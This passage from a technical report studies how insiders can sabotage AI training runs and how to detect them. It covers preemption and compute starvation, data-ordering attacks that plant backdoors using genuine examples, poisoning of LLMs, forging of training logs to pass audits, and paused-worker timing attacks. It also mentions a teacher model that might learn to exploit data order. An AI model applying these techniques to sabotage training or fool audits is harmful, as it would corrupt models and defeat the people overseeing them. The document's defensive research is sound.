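Reflection's training jobs used 16 of the 18 machines in each rack, and the other two ran lower-priority work until a training job needed them. Detecting a failure, shutting down and rescheduling took a median of 5.5 minutes. If each of the 103 recoveries had included a 12-hour wait for machines, the run would have taken more than seven weeks longer.

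Restarting takes up a larger share of a short job's time than of a long one's. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, studied Meta's recommendation models, which train continually on fresh data. One job on 128 GPUs took 51 minutes to start, mostly to compile the model's code. That was 34 per cent of the job's total time, but would be about 0.2 per cent of a three-week run. The researchers calculate that a job on 1,000 GPUs, restarted three times a day, could lose up to 3,400 GPU-hours daily. They call preemption the "main culprit" among scheduling losses.

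Ding and colleagues also describe how engineers at Meta misdiagnosed a drop in efficiency across the company's fleet. The engineers first blamed failures in the training programs, because the daily number of failures had risen. After adjusting for the number of jobs and excluding preemptions, they found that the failure rate had fallen. More preemption and longer queues had caused the drop in efficiency. The engineers found this only because they were already timing each phase of every job separately.

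Low-priority jobs have by far the highest interruption rates. Duan and colleagues studied spot tasks on the Alibaba cluster. These tasks run on spare capacity and lose it when high-priority work arrives. Their eviction rate averaged 49.5 per cent over four weeks, peaking at 93.53 per cent in the late morning and falling to 2.31 per cent at quiet times. On a cluster like this, an operator who moves a job from a protected class to a spot class gives it a roughly even chance of eviction.

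### How unequal computing skews research

A project that runs short of computing has to cut something, and the cuts can change its conclusions. Researchers often test a training method several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting weights and the shuffling of its data. Suppose method A scores one point higher than method B on average on some benchmark, and each method's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. If the researchers run five seeds of each, B will have the higher average score about 6 per cent of the time, but if they have enough computing for only one seed of each, B will score higher about 24 per cent of the time.

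Unequal numbers of runs bias comparisons between methods if teams report their best result. Suppose two methods are equally good. If one team tries ten variants of the first and reports the highest score, that score will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the score of a team that could try only one variant of the second. Anyone comparing the two scores would choose the first method, even though the difference came from having more GPU-hours.

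Short runs favour methods that learn quickly at first. For example, suppose that after $t$ thousand updates method A has a loss of $2.2 + 1/t$ and method B has a loss of $2.0 + 3/t$, where lower is better. After 5,000 updates, A's loss is 2.4 and B's is 2.6. After 20,000 updates, A's is 2.25 and B's is 2.15. A project that has to stop at 5,000 updates will drop B, the better method, because its records accurately show A ahead at that point.

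Evaluations have deadlines as well. Suppose a safety test needs 20 hours of compute before a release meeting on Friday morning, and its developers submit it at 9 a.m. on Monday. If it waits 64 hours, the low-priority wait in the first row of the earlier table, it finishes on Thursday evening. If it waits 113 hours, it starts early on Saturday, and the managers must either postpone the release or go ahead without the result.

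Tests like this may well be the jobs that wait. Kokolis and colleagues report that more than 40 per cent of jobs on Meta's larger cluster used a single GPU, for development or evaluation, and that small jobs usually had the lowest priority. An organisation can remove much of the risk by requiring the test result before release, because a delay in the queue then delays the release too.

### Disputes over computing at OpenAI

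Two disputes at OpenAI show how the allocation of computing power can shape research even when nobody breaks a rule. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the work who said the team never received anything close to that.

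The pledge was hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. In practice, the team drew on a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published some results, but the same source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got only 1 or 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

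Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in public. They thanked him, said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach based on rigorous testing of the models then in development. In Kahn's account of the reply, they did not address the 20 per cent.

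The second dispute concerned research outside OpenAI's main products. In early 2026 the Financial Times interviewed ten current and former employees for an article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who did not work on large language models often had their requests refused, or received too little to validate their research. Researchers in that position run too few seeds and stop runs too early. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data, left in January after the company's leaders rejected his appeals for more computing and staff.

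Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. People familiar with the dispute said Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing one was more promising.

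The executives were dividing scarce computing, which is part of their job and not sabotage, and they may have judged the research correctly. Most of the critics were anonymous, and some had left after losing an argument. Still, in both accounts, access to computing determined which ideas people could test. A queue operator could have a similar influence on a smaller scale, without having to justify the choice at a budget meeting.

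*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's later estimate for its new monitoring, made as the company paused some frontier training. The figure matches the old pledge, but monitoring models is different from the research the Superalignment team wanted to do.

### Protecting jobs from lost work and starvation

The simplest protection against preemption is to save more often, up to a point. If each save pauses training for a time $w$ and interruptions come every $M$ on average, the share of time lost to saving and to repeated work is roughly

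$$\frac{w}{\Delta} + \frac{\Delta}{2M}, \quad \text{which is smallest when} \quad \Delta = \sqrt{2wM}$$

If training is interrupted once a day and each checkpoint takes five minutes to save, the best interval between checkpoints is two hours, or 38 minutes if saving takes only 30 seconds. Ding and colleagues cut the pause in training during each save by 77 per cent across Meta's fleet, partly by copying the checkpoint into ordinary memory and uploading it while training continued.

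However, saving more often does not shorten the wait in the queue. In the 1,024-GPU example, saving every ten minutes instead of every hour would recover about four hours of the month, while the run spends 120 hours waiting for machines.

Ding and colleagues propose that training programs report when they have just saved their progress, so that the scheduler can stop those jobs first. They also let a team's administrator set how many minutes the team's jobs wait for free machines before evicting other jobs, and they added a check for jobs that the scheduler repeatedly starts and stops. They could not separate the effect of these changes from everything else happening on the clusters.

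Meta's research clusters protect every job from preemption for its first two hours, but a job can still lose much of the work done in that time. Suppose a job takes 15 minutes to restart and saves after each hour of training. If Slurm preempts it at the two-hour mark, it has used the machines for two hours but keeps only one hour of progress. It then goes back to the queue, and the same thing can happen again.

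To limit repeated preemption, a scheduler must keep a record of each job's past preemptions. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a scheduler that never preempts guaranteed jobs. For other jobs, it adds the time each has already lost to preemption to the penalty for stopping it again, so a job that has been preempted several times is less likely to be chosen.

*OAK* (Alibab and Barrak, 2026) uses a job's history in nearly the opposite way. Its scheduler multiplies a job's expected useful output by a restart factor, which is the job's productive time divided by the sum of its productive time, time spent saving and restoring, and a fixed restart penalty. A job that has lost half its time to restarts therefore scores lower than one that has run smoothly. This may be sensible when the restarts come from faults that are likely to recur. But if an operator caused them, each interruption would compound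 the damage by making the job less likely to get machines. Alibab and Barrak acknowledge that the score cannot yet distinguish failures caused by users from those caused by the system.

Guaranteed minimum shares keep a team's work moving when higher-priority classes are busy, but a reserved share often sits idle. Chugh and colleagues found substantial idle capacity in Azure's reserved pools, probably because customers feared they would not get scarce GPUs back if they released them. Lending the idle machines helps others until the owner needs them. In one of their examples, a long job borrows another customer's machines, and that customer's next two jobs start late.

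A small reserve for returning owners may not be enough either, because jobs arrive in bursts. More than half of the pools had at least one five-minute period when new jobs required more machines than the whole pool contained. Chugh and colleagues built a scheduler that predicts how long jobs will run and how much work each pool will soon have, and lends machines accordingly. Jobs finished 2.83 times faster on average than with Azure's existing scheduler, and owners faced far fewer delays than simple sharing would cause.

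Duan and colleagues instead guarantee low-priority tasks a minimum running time, and forecast high-priority demand to decide how many such tasks to admit. In production, this cut evictions of low-priority tasks by 33 per cent and their queueing by 44.1 per cent. Both systems depend on forecasts, so an operator who brings in a burst of urgent work could disrupt them.

An ageing rule protects against starvation by raising a job's priority as it waits. In OAK, a job's score is multiplied by

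$$K = \min\left(e^{0.01\,T},\ 100\right)$$

where $T$ is the time it has waited. After 400 units of time, the multiplier is about 55, enough to lift an otherwise mediocre job above nearly everything else. The exponential barely affects short waits and promotes very long ones sharply. Alibab and Barrak cap it at 100 because one very old job could otherwise dominate the cluster, and users could submit jobs just to let them age.

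In simulations of a 12-GPU cluster with frequent failures, OAK cut the longest completion time by 58 to 76 per cent compared with the scheduler it was based on. The restart factor seems to explain much of that, since it produced similar gains in a separate comparison. With no failures, OAK only came within 4 per cent of the best rival that optimised for useful output. The case for ageing therefore depends more on its logic than on these results.

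Ageing prevents starvation only if age can eventually outweigh everything else in the priority formula. At a Slurm site that gives age little weight, a job can stay behind newer work indefinitely. A fixed limit on waiting, after which a job goes to the front of the queue, is a stronger guarantee. The limit has to count from submission and include time on hold, or an operator could extend the wait by putting the job on hold.

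## How the order of training data can change a model

Control over the order in which examples reach the model is more serious than the ability to delay a job. A delay doesn't change the job's calculations, but a different order can produce different weights even when every example is genuine and correctly labeled.

### Why order matters

Take the earlier example of a model with a single weight, now written θ, and reduce the step size to 0.1. Example A has the loss ½θ² and example B has the loss ½(θ − 1)². Starting from θ = 0, training on A then B gives θ = 0.10, while training on B then A gives θ = 0.09.

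Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give a general formula for this effect. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the minibatch method of training.) Let $L_j$ be the loss on the $j$th batch. After one pass through $N$ batches, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

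The first sum is the same in any order. The second sum pairs each batch with every earlier batch and multiplies the earlier batch's gradient by the later batch's curvature, the rate at which the later batch's gradient changes as the weights change. In the example, both curvatures are 1. If A comes first, the earlier gradient is 0, so the second sum adds nothing and the result is 0.10. If B comes first, the earlier gradient is −1, so the second sum subtracts 0.1², or 0.01, and the result is 0.09.

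Smaller steps shrink the effect. With a step size of 0.01, the two results are 0.0100 and 0.0099, so the gap falls from about 10 per cent of the distance moved to 1 per cent. However, a pass through 1,000 batches contains almost half a million pairs of batches, and the order within each pair has a small effect. These effects tend to cancel when the batches are in random order, but they can add up when someone chooses the order.

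The effects of order can also persist. If training repeats A then B indefinitely with a step size of 0.1, the weight at the end of each pass settles at 0.526. If it repeats B then A, the weight settles at 0.474. The best compromise between the two examples is 0.5, but the most recent examples have the most influence. Sorting makes the gap much larger. Repeating ten copies of A followed by ten of B leaves the weight at 0.74 after each pass, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.26.

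If the examples are instead mixed so that every batch contains one A and one B, every batch has the same gradient, θ − 0.5, and the order of the batches makes no difference. The effect of reordering batches therefore depends on how much they differ.

### Reordering, reshuffling and replacing

Shumailov and colleagues introduced data order as a means of attack and tested three capabilities an attacker might have. Reordering changes the sequence of whole batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves examples between batches, although the model still sees each example once per pass. Replacement repeats some genuine examples and leaves out others, so it changes which data the model learns from as well as the order.

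The researchers tested reordering and reshuffling on three standard tasks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG News contains short news texts to sort by topic. The table gives the best test accuracy of each model, trained on batches of 32 examples. The ranges cover four ways of choosing the order.

| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
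|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordered batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Reshuffled examples | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 12 points. Reshuffling did far more damage than even the table shows, because the table lists the image models' best scores, which they reached in the first pass, while the attacker was still only collecting data. For nearly all of the remaining passes, they did little better than guessing, which gives about 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

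On AG News, reordering had almost no effect, but reshuffling greatly reduced accuracy under three of the four ordering rules and reduced it by less than 2 points under the fourth. Each figure comes from one run. Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation at 1 to 3 points for the image tasks and up to 15 for text, so the image results are much more reliable.

An engineer who watched only training accuracy would have missed the reordering and thought the run was going better than usual. The reordered CIFAR-10 models scored over 99 per cent on their own training examples, against 95.5 per cent for the model with random order, but they had memorised the training set and generalised less well.

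Drawing new batches for every pass, a common precaution, removed most of the damage from reordering. Accuracy then fell by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and at most about 3 on CIFAR-100. Drawing new batches also changed the random cropping and rotation of the images, so the experiment does not show how much each change helped. Reshuffling still held CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 35 per cent or less, because the attacker rebuilt the batches after the program had drawn them.

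Even a brief attack can have a lasting effect on accuracy. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker reordered the batches only in the tenth pass and left the order random for the rest of the run. At the hundredth pass, the model was still 3 points less accurate.

### Backdoors from genuine examples

Replacement can lower a model's accuracy or, more worryingly, plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern drawn over a photograph. Attackers usually plant one by adding altered examples to the training data, but Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors using only unaltered, correctly labelled images.

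The method works because the model learns from the average gradient of each batch, and quite different batches can have similar averages. An attacker can therefore select ordinary photographs that push the weights in roughly the same direction as a batch of altered photographs would. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with two triggers, a flag-like pattern over the whole picture and a set of nine white lines. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer, with the standard deviation across target classes.

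| Trigger and attacker's access | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, with access to the model | 91% ± 13 | 77% ± 17 | 69% ± 21 |
| Flag, without access to the model | 56% ± 20 | 49% ± 23 | 68% ± 19 |
| Lines, with access to the model | 34% ± 7 | 25% ± 4 | 22% ± 4 |
| Lines, without access to the model | 18% ± 4 | 17% ± 5 | 16% ± 4 |

The figure was about 10 per cent without any attack and over 99 per cent with altered training images. The flag backdoor often worked, but its success varied widely with the class the attacker wanted. The white lines barely worked for an attacker without access to the model.

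The paper's summary gives 91 per cent for an attacker with access to the model and 68 per cent for one without, but the first figure comes from batches of 32 and the second from batches of 128. With batches of 32 in both cases, the figures are 91 and 56 per cent.

A standard accuracy test would probably have missed the flag backdoor. When the batch size was 32 and the attacker had access to the model, ordinary test accuracy was 78.5 per cent, compared with 79.6 per cent for normal training.

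The researchers also planted a backdoor in a small text classifier, triggered by a string of 50 commas. It worked 69 per cent of the time with batches of 32 but only 5 per cent with batches of 128. This is probably because a larger batch's gradient is usually closer to the average for the whole dataset, which makes it harder to find a genuine batch that pushes the model in an unusual direction. Large language models use far bigger batches than any of these.

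### What the attacker has to see

Shumailov and colleagues describe a "blackbox" attacker who cannot see the model's weights or errors but sees every batch on its way to the model. The attacker trains a second, smaller model on those batches and uses the smaller model's errors to decide what the real model should see next. This attacker therefore has more access than an insider who can see neither the data nor the weights.

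The attack requires reading the examples and their labels, enough computing power to train the second model, and a position from which to rearrange data during the run. The paper lists some possible positions: the operating system's file handling, the disk, the storage manager, the software that samples the data, and the training program's code for fetching batches in advance. A data-loading engineer or a machine administrator might have access to one of these, but a queue operator normally would not. The results are therefore good evidence about people who handle data, but they reveal little about people who only schedule jobs.

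The attacker also needs time to learn what the data contains. In the reordering and reshuffling experiments, the attacker collected examples during the first pass and began to interfere in the second. Many language models are trained on most of their text only once, which would leave no second pass to manipulate. Somebody who could read the stored data before the run would not need the first pass to collect examples.

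In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with even more access, who knows the model, the loss function and the training data. They consider this realistic for an insider who controls part of the training pipeline. The attack exploits a weakness of the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a neuron's input is negative for every example, its gradient is also zero and it stops learning.

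The researchers looked for an order that would push neurons into this state. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and put 100 chosen images first. After five passes, test accuracy was 95.04 per cent, compared with 95.93 per cent for normal training, a difference of 89 images out of 10,000.

Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. The loss in accuracy also did not rise steadily with the number of images they ordered. Choosing 50 images lowered accuracy by 0.26 points, while choosing 20 lowered it by 0.54. All the affected models were still improving over the five passes. When the researchers instead added 200 artificial images, accuracy in most cases fell to between 86 and 88 per cent, even though the program shuffled the data. In this experiment, adding examples lowered accuracy about ten times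 as much as ordering them did.

### What somebody can do without reading the data

The order of training data can matter a great deal even when the person who chose it knew nothing about the data. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set contained 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. LeDoux compared four orders, using the same examples and starting weights for each.

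| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| A regular pattern, the same in every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| A random order, the same in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random order in every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

The second row matters most for an insider who controls only seeds. A random number generator chose that order without reference to the task, yet the model reached near-perfect accuracy when the order was repeated and failed when it was not. LeDoux explains that a repeated order pushes the weights in a consistent direction, while the pushes from fresh random orders cancel. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where drawing new batches for every pass removed most of the effect of reordering.

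The experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Addition with remainders has a cyclic structure, like the hours on a clock, and LeDoux notes that almost any fixed order of such numbers contains patterns that help with the task, which may not be true of other tasks. When LeDoux used a smaller version of the problem and showed the network about a quarter of all pairs, it also learned under fresh random orders. The fixed random order then reduced the number of passes by only 9 to 32 per cent, depending on one training setting.

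The network had only two layers, and LeDoux tested the fresh random order on the large problem with only one seed. LeDoux also cites Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, who ran thousands of ordering experiments and found that presenting clean data in order of difficulty brought only marginal benefits.

The seed fixes the order of the data, but an insider who controlled only the seed could not tell which seeds give a harmful order. To choose one, the insider would have to compare the results of runs with many seeds or examine the data. Turning off reshuffling between passes would be easier, and it might help the model, harm it or make no difference.

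Training programs usually read data from large files called shards, and a shard's name may show that it contains French web pages or Python code. Someone who could order the shards without opening them could use the names to put all the data from one source at the end. In the example with one weight, that kind of sorting moved the result from 0.5 to 0.74. In a real run, the effect would depend on whether the program mixes examples from many shards before it forms batches.

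Document lengths are a weaker clue to the kind of text, but they help because chat messages, news articles and books differ in length. Some training programs group texts of similar length to save computing, so an order based on length might not look suspicious. Neither Shumailov and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only names or lengths, so their results do not show how much damage such an attacker could do.

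A queue operator can still affect the data indirectly, by interrupting a run whose software does not save its position in the data. Suppose a run should go through its data once in 30 days, but the operator preempts it every three days. If the program shuffles all the data again after each restart, it trains the model on a random tenth of the data in each three-day stretch. After ten stretches, the model has not been trained on 35 per cent of the examples and has been trained on 26 per cent of them more than once. If the program instead returns to the start of the same order each time, it trains the model on the first tenth of the data ten times and on nothing else.

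This resembles replacement, but the operator cannot choose which examples the model misses. It is still worth testing for because it lets someone with no access to the data change what a model learns from.

### Evidence from language models

Data order leaves a measurable trace in language models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Pythia, a family of open research models. They compared each model's loss on a piece of training text with its average loss on unseen text. If the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and the loss on a training text is 3.0, the model's memorisation score for that text is 0.2.

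On average, the score peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text, then gradually declined. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on the data in another random order, the pattern no longer matched the original sequence, which confirmed that the order had caused it.

This gives some support to the idea that whoever controls the last part of the data has extra influence, but slightly better recall of recent text is a much smaller effect than a backdoor or a serious loss of ability.

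*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) covers a more dangerous combination, poisoned text and control over its order. The researchers added poisoned text to the training data of Pythia models so that a trigger would make them switch from English to German. They then varied the order of the poisoned samples and how densely they packed them into batches, to test whether either affected the attack's success. This kind of attack needs someone who can add text to the dataset, so an insider who controls only the order could at most help an accomplice who has that access.

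The image experiments do not transfer easily to language models. Poolside's XS.2 trained on 24 million tokens per batch, whereas Shumailov and colleagues used at most 128 examples per batch. Bigger batches tend to resemble one another more, provided the program mixes its sources well. If one batch is all code and the next all French, order could matter more than the image results suggest.

### Fixing the order in advance

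The most direct protection is to make the order depend only on a seed and the current step number. The training program can then work out which examples come next after any interruption, and a queue operator cannot change the order by stopping the job. The program should not take a new seed from the clock or the job number when it restarts, because each restart would then produce a new order.

Someone who can read the data and choose the seed for the shuffle could test a million seeds on a laptop and keep one whose order has a property that occurs by chance only once in a million. Each test requires only shuffling the data and checking the order, without any training.

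A team can stop anyone from changing the seed later by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, before the run. Anyone who later learns the seed can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can recover a long random seed from the hash alone. Choi and colleagues include a method for proving that the trainer committed to a seed in advance.

Committing to a seed does not prove that its owner chose it fairly. One solution is for two people from different teams to each pick a random number, exchange hashes of the numbers, and only then reveal them and add them together to make the seed. If either person chose honestly, the other cannot steer the result. Refusing to reveal a number should count as an incident, because otherwise a person could refuse in order to get a second attempt at the seed.

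Another solution is a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The team first freezes the code and the list of training files, then announces which future number it will use to set the training order, so nobody on the team can know the order while they can still change the data.

LeDoux recommends a similar separation when one AI model prepares training data for another, with an independent process shuffling the data. If developers reward the teacher model for the student's results, the teacher could learn to exploit data order without anybody intending it. LeDoux did not test such a pair of models, but the precaution takes little effort and applies equally to an agent that manages experiments.

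Some runs need a partly deliberate order. For example, developers may save their best data for the end of training. They can write down the mixture for each stage in advance and use the seed to shuffle the data within each stage. A reviewer can then see which part of the order somebody chose.

### Recording the order

Fixing a seed is useful only if the model receives the data in the order the seed produces. In the reshuffling experiments, the attacker let the program draw its random batches and then substituted others, so checking the seed alone would not have revealed the attack.

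The training program can record the fingerprint of each example as it reaches the model. Another program can later work out the intended order from the seed and compare it with the record. This check covers every batch and needs no GPUs. It would reveal reordering, reshuffling and replacement, as well as data repeated or missing after a restart.

The log is small. If each batch contains 24 million tokens in sequences of about 8,000 tokens, it has roughly 3,000 sequences. With an 8-byte fingerprint for each sequence, the log for a run of 100,000 steps takes up about 2.4 gigabytes, far less than the training data.

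The people who run the data loader should not be able to edit the log, and each batch is best recorded as close as possible to the calculation that uses it. Even then, somebody who controls the training program could make it record one batch and train on another. Catching that requires checking the model itself.

### Replaying parts of a run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses the term "training transcript" for a full record of a run's settings (including the random seed), data sequence and saved checkpoints. An inspector with the transcript could in principle repeat the run and compare the results, but this would take as much computing as the original.

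Proof of learning, a scheme from 2021, reduces the work of verifying a training run by checking it in pieces. The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed in the log, and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*). A small distance is acceptable because the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different hardware. The scheme's original purpose was to show that somebody had done the work of training a model.

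Choi and colleagues express the distance as a fraction of how far the weights moved. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are consecutive checkpoints and $\hat{W}_i$ is the result of the replay, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

Suppose the log for the one-weight model lists B before A, but the model saw A first. The replay gives 0.09 and the checkpoint contains 0.10, an error of about 11 per cent of their mean. With a step size of 0.01, the error is 1 per cent. A replay can therefore miss a changed order when the steps are small and the hardware noise is large.

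Replaying a random sample of segments can also miss interference. If an insider interfered with ten of a run's 100 segments, an inspector who replays five at random has a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the insider interfered with only one segment, the chance is 5 per cent.

Choi and colleagues therefore add tests that need less computing, so an inspector can run them on every segment. One test uses the memorisation score, which should jump for a segment's text at the next checkpoint if the model really trained on that segment at the time recorded in the log. The inspector can check this on a sample of the text, without repeating any training. The researchers call their goal proof of training data, meaning evidence of exactly which data produced a model. Their tests can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing needed for a run.

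The tests do not provide a mathematical guarantee, and Choi and colleagues expect them to miss changes that affect only a few examples. The inspector must also be able to see the data and the weights, which is a serious obstacle for an outside regulator but much less of one for a company checking its own staff.

### The forging objection

A false log can still pass a replay. Thudi and colleagues showed that somebody can replace a batch in the log with another that produces almost the same update, which is called forging. In the one-weight model, a batch containing A and B has the gradient θ − 0.5, and so does a single example with the loss ½(θ − 0.5)². The weights after the update are identical, so inspecting them cannot reveal which of the two the model saw.

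Thudi and colleagues studied "unlearning", where a company promises to remove a person's data from a model. The company could leave the model unchanged and edit the data log so that the person's data never appears. In experiments on MNIST with a small image network, they found substitute batches that reproduced an update with an error of about one part in a million, measured as distance between the weights. Larger batches made this easier because their averages are more alike. The researchers concluded that checkpoints and a data log cannot by themselves prove that a model never saw a particular example.

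In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues asked whether the errors from data forging are small enough to escape notice. They repeated training steps on several kinds of network to measure the normal noise, which arises because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than this noise. An inspector who rejects any error larger than the noise would therefore catch most of these forgeries.

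Some inspectors could set the threshold at zero. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof by Baluta and others that existing forging methods cannot reproduce an update exactly. A zero threshold requires the original hardware and software, which a company checking its own runs often has but an outside inspector may not. LeDoux's software repeats a run bit for bit in the same environment, but it ran on a single GPU. A run across thousands would be much harder to repeat exactly.

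Fixing the order in advance also makes forging much harder. Thudi and colleagues let the forger use the data in any order, and so search freely for a substitute batch. If the seed and the list of files determine every batch, a substituted batch will no longer match them. Choi and colleagues report that their commitment to a fixed order rules out the known forging attacks.

Thudi and colleagues warn that banning edits to the log is not enough, because a company can write a new log and present it as the original. This is a problem when the whole company is dishonest. Forging the log is harder for an insider if another team receives it during the run, because the forged copy would have to match a record the insider cannot change.

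## How the timing of workers can change a model

A model can also change because of when its workers run, even if every worker receives the right examples in the right order. Whether this can happen depends mainly on whether training is synchronous or asynchronous.

In synchronous training, a pause delays the run but does not change the update. If one worker in a run on 16,384 GPUs pauses for ten minutes, the whole run stops and loses about 2,700 GPU-hours.

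In asynchronous training, the other workers carry on, so the paused worker's gradient arrives stale. With a staleness of $k$, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla L(w_{t-k})$$

This normally does little harm because workers run at similar speeds, which keeps $k$ small. But someone who can pause a worker can make $k$ as large as they like.

### Damage from a paused worker

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) first showed that control over when workers run can by itself damage a model, even inside protected hardware. Earlier research had shown only that hostile scheduling could slow training down. In the experiments, each worker was a thread or process, which the operating system can pause and resume separately. The protection was an enclave, an area of memory that the operating system cannot read or alter. A customer can use an enclave to check that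 a cloud provider is training on the right data with the right code, but the operating system still decides when each worker runs.

The simplest attack exploits the learning rate, which usually falls during training. In the paper's schedule, it starts at 0.1, falls to 0.01 after 150 passes through the data and falls again to 0.001 after 250. Each worker keeps its own copy of the rate. If an attacker pauses a worker early in the run and resumes it at the end, the worker still uses a rate of 0.1, so its update is 100 times too large. This happens even if the worker reads the current weights after it resumes and computes an up-to-date gradient.

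A step in the right direction can still overshoot if it is too large. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and a loss of $25w^2$, so the best value is 0 and the gradient is $50w$. If $w$ is 0.1, a step with a learning rate of 0.001 moves it to 0.095, which is slightly better. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to −0.4, and the loss rises from 0.25 to 4.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, using the same CIFAR-10 photographs as the data-order experiments. The model was over 90 per cent accurate before the attack. Oversized updates could reduce its accuracy to about 10 per cent, the level of an untrained model, although this usually took more than one update. The model recovers if training continues, so the damage lasts only if the run ends soon afterwards.

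A second attack makes the model favour a class the attacker has chosen. A batch of 64 photographs has six or seven from each class on average, but occasionally, by chance, it has 19 from one class. If the paused worker is holding such a batch, its oversized update pushes the model towards that class. With batches of 32 or 64, the model predicted the chosen class 23 to 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent normally. With batches of 128, which are rarely so uneven, the figure was 11 to 17 per cent.

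The third attack uses stale gradients and does not need an old learning rate. Many workers compute gradients from the same weights, then apply them one after another. The attack worked only when the batches all leaned towards the same class, and it took tens or hundreds of workers. With ordinary batches, even large numbers of stale updates made no noticeable difference to a fully trained model.

| Attack | What is out of date | What the attacker needs besides the power to pause workers | Effect |
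|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | Learning rate | No knowledge of the data | Accuracy can fall to the untrained level |
| Favour one class | Learning rate | Knowledge of the labels in each batch | Predictions of the class rise from about 10% to as much as 37% |
| Many stale updates | Gradients | Knowledge of the labels, and many workers | Lower accuracy and a bias towards one class |

Knowing the labels in each batch may be easier than it sounds. The public training code that the researchers attacked used a constant random seed, so anyone with the labels could work out every batch in advance. This is a good reason to publish only the hash of a seed until the run is over.

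The researchers measured the damage by loading a saved model and applying the harmful updates to it. A prototype they built on a computer with enclave hardware also showed that an operating system could recognise an uneven batch and hold back the worker that had it. The prototype did not compute gradients, so neither experiment carried out the whole attack on a real training run. The results are strong evidence of what a badly timed update does to a small image model, but weaker evidence that somebody could cause such an update unnoticed.

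The attack also requires control of the operating system, which a machine administrator has but a queue operator normally lacks. An operator who suspends a whole job pauses all its workers together, so none falls behind the others. If the workers run as separate jobs, however, the operator can suspend just one and make it fall behind.

### Large pretraining runs are mostly synchronous

*Game of Threads* has little direct application today to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of making a language model. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in pretraining, describes large jobs as typically synchronous. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Meta, likewise reports that most large-scale systems are fully synchronous.

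A paused worker in such a run causes a stall that everyone notices, but the stall may be hard to trace because all the other workers slow down too. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool to find the GPU that the others are waiting for. They tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. An engineer would still have to find out whether somebody had paused the worker on purpose.

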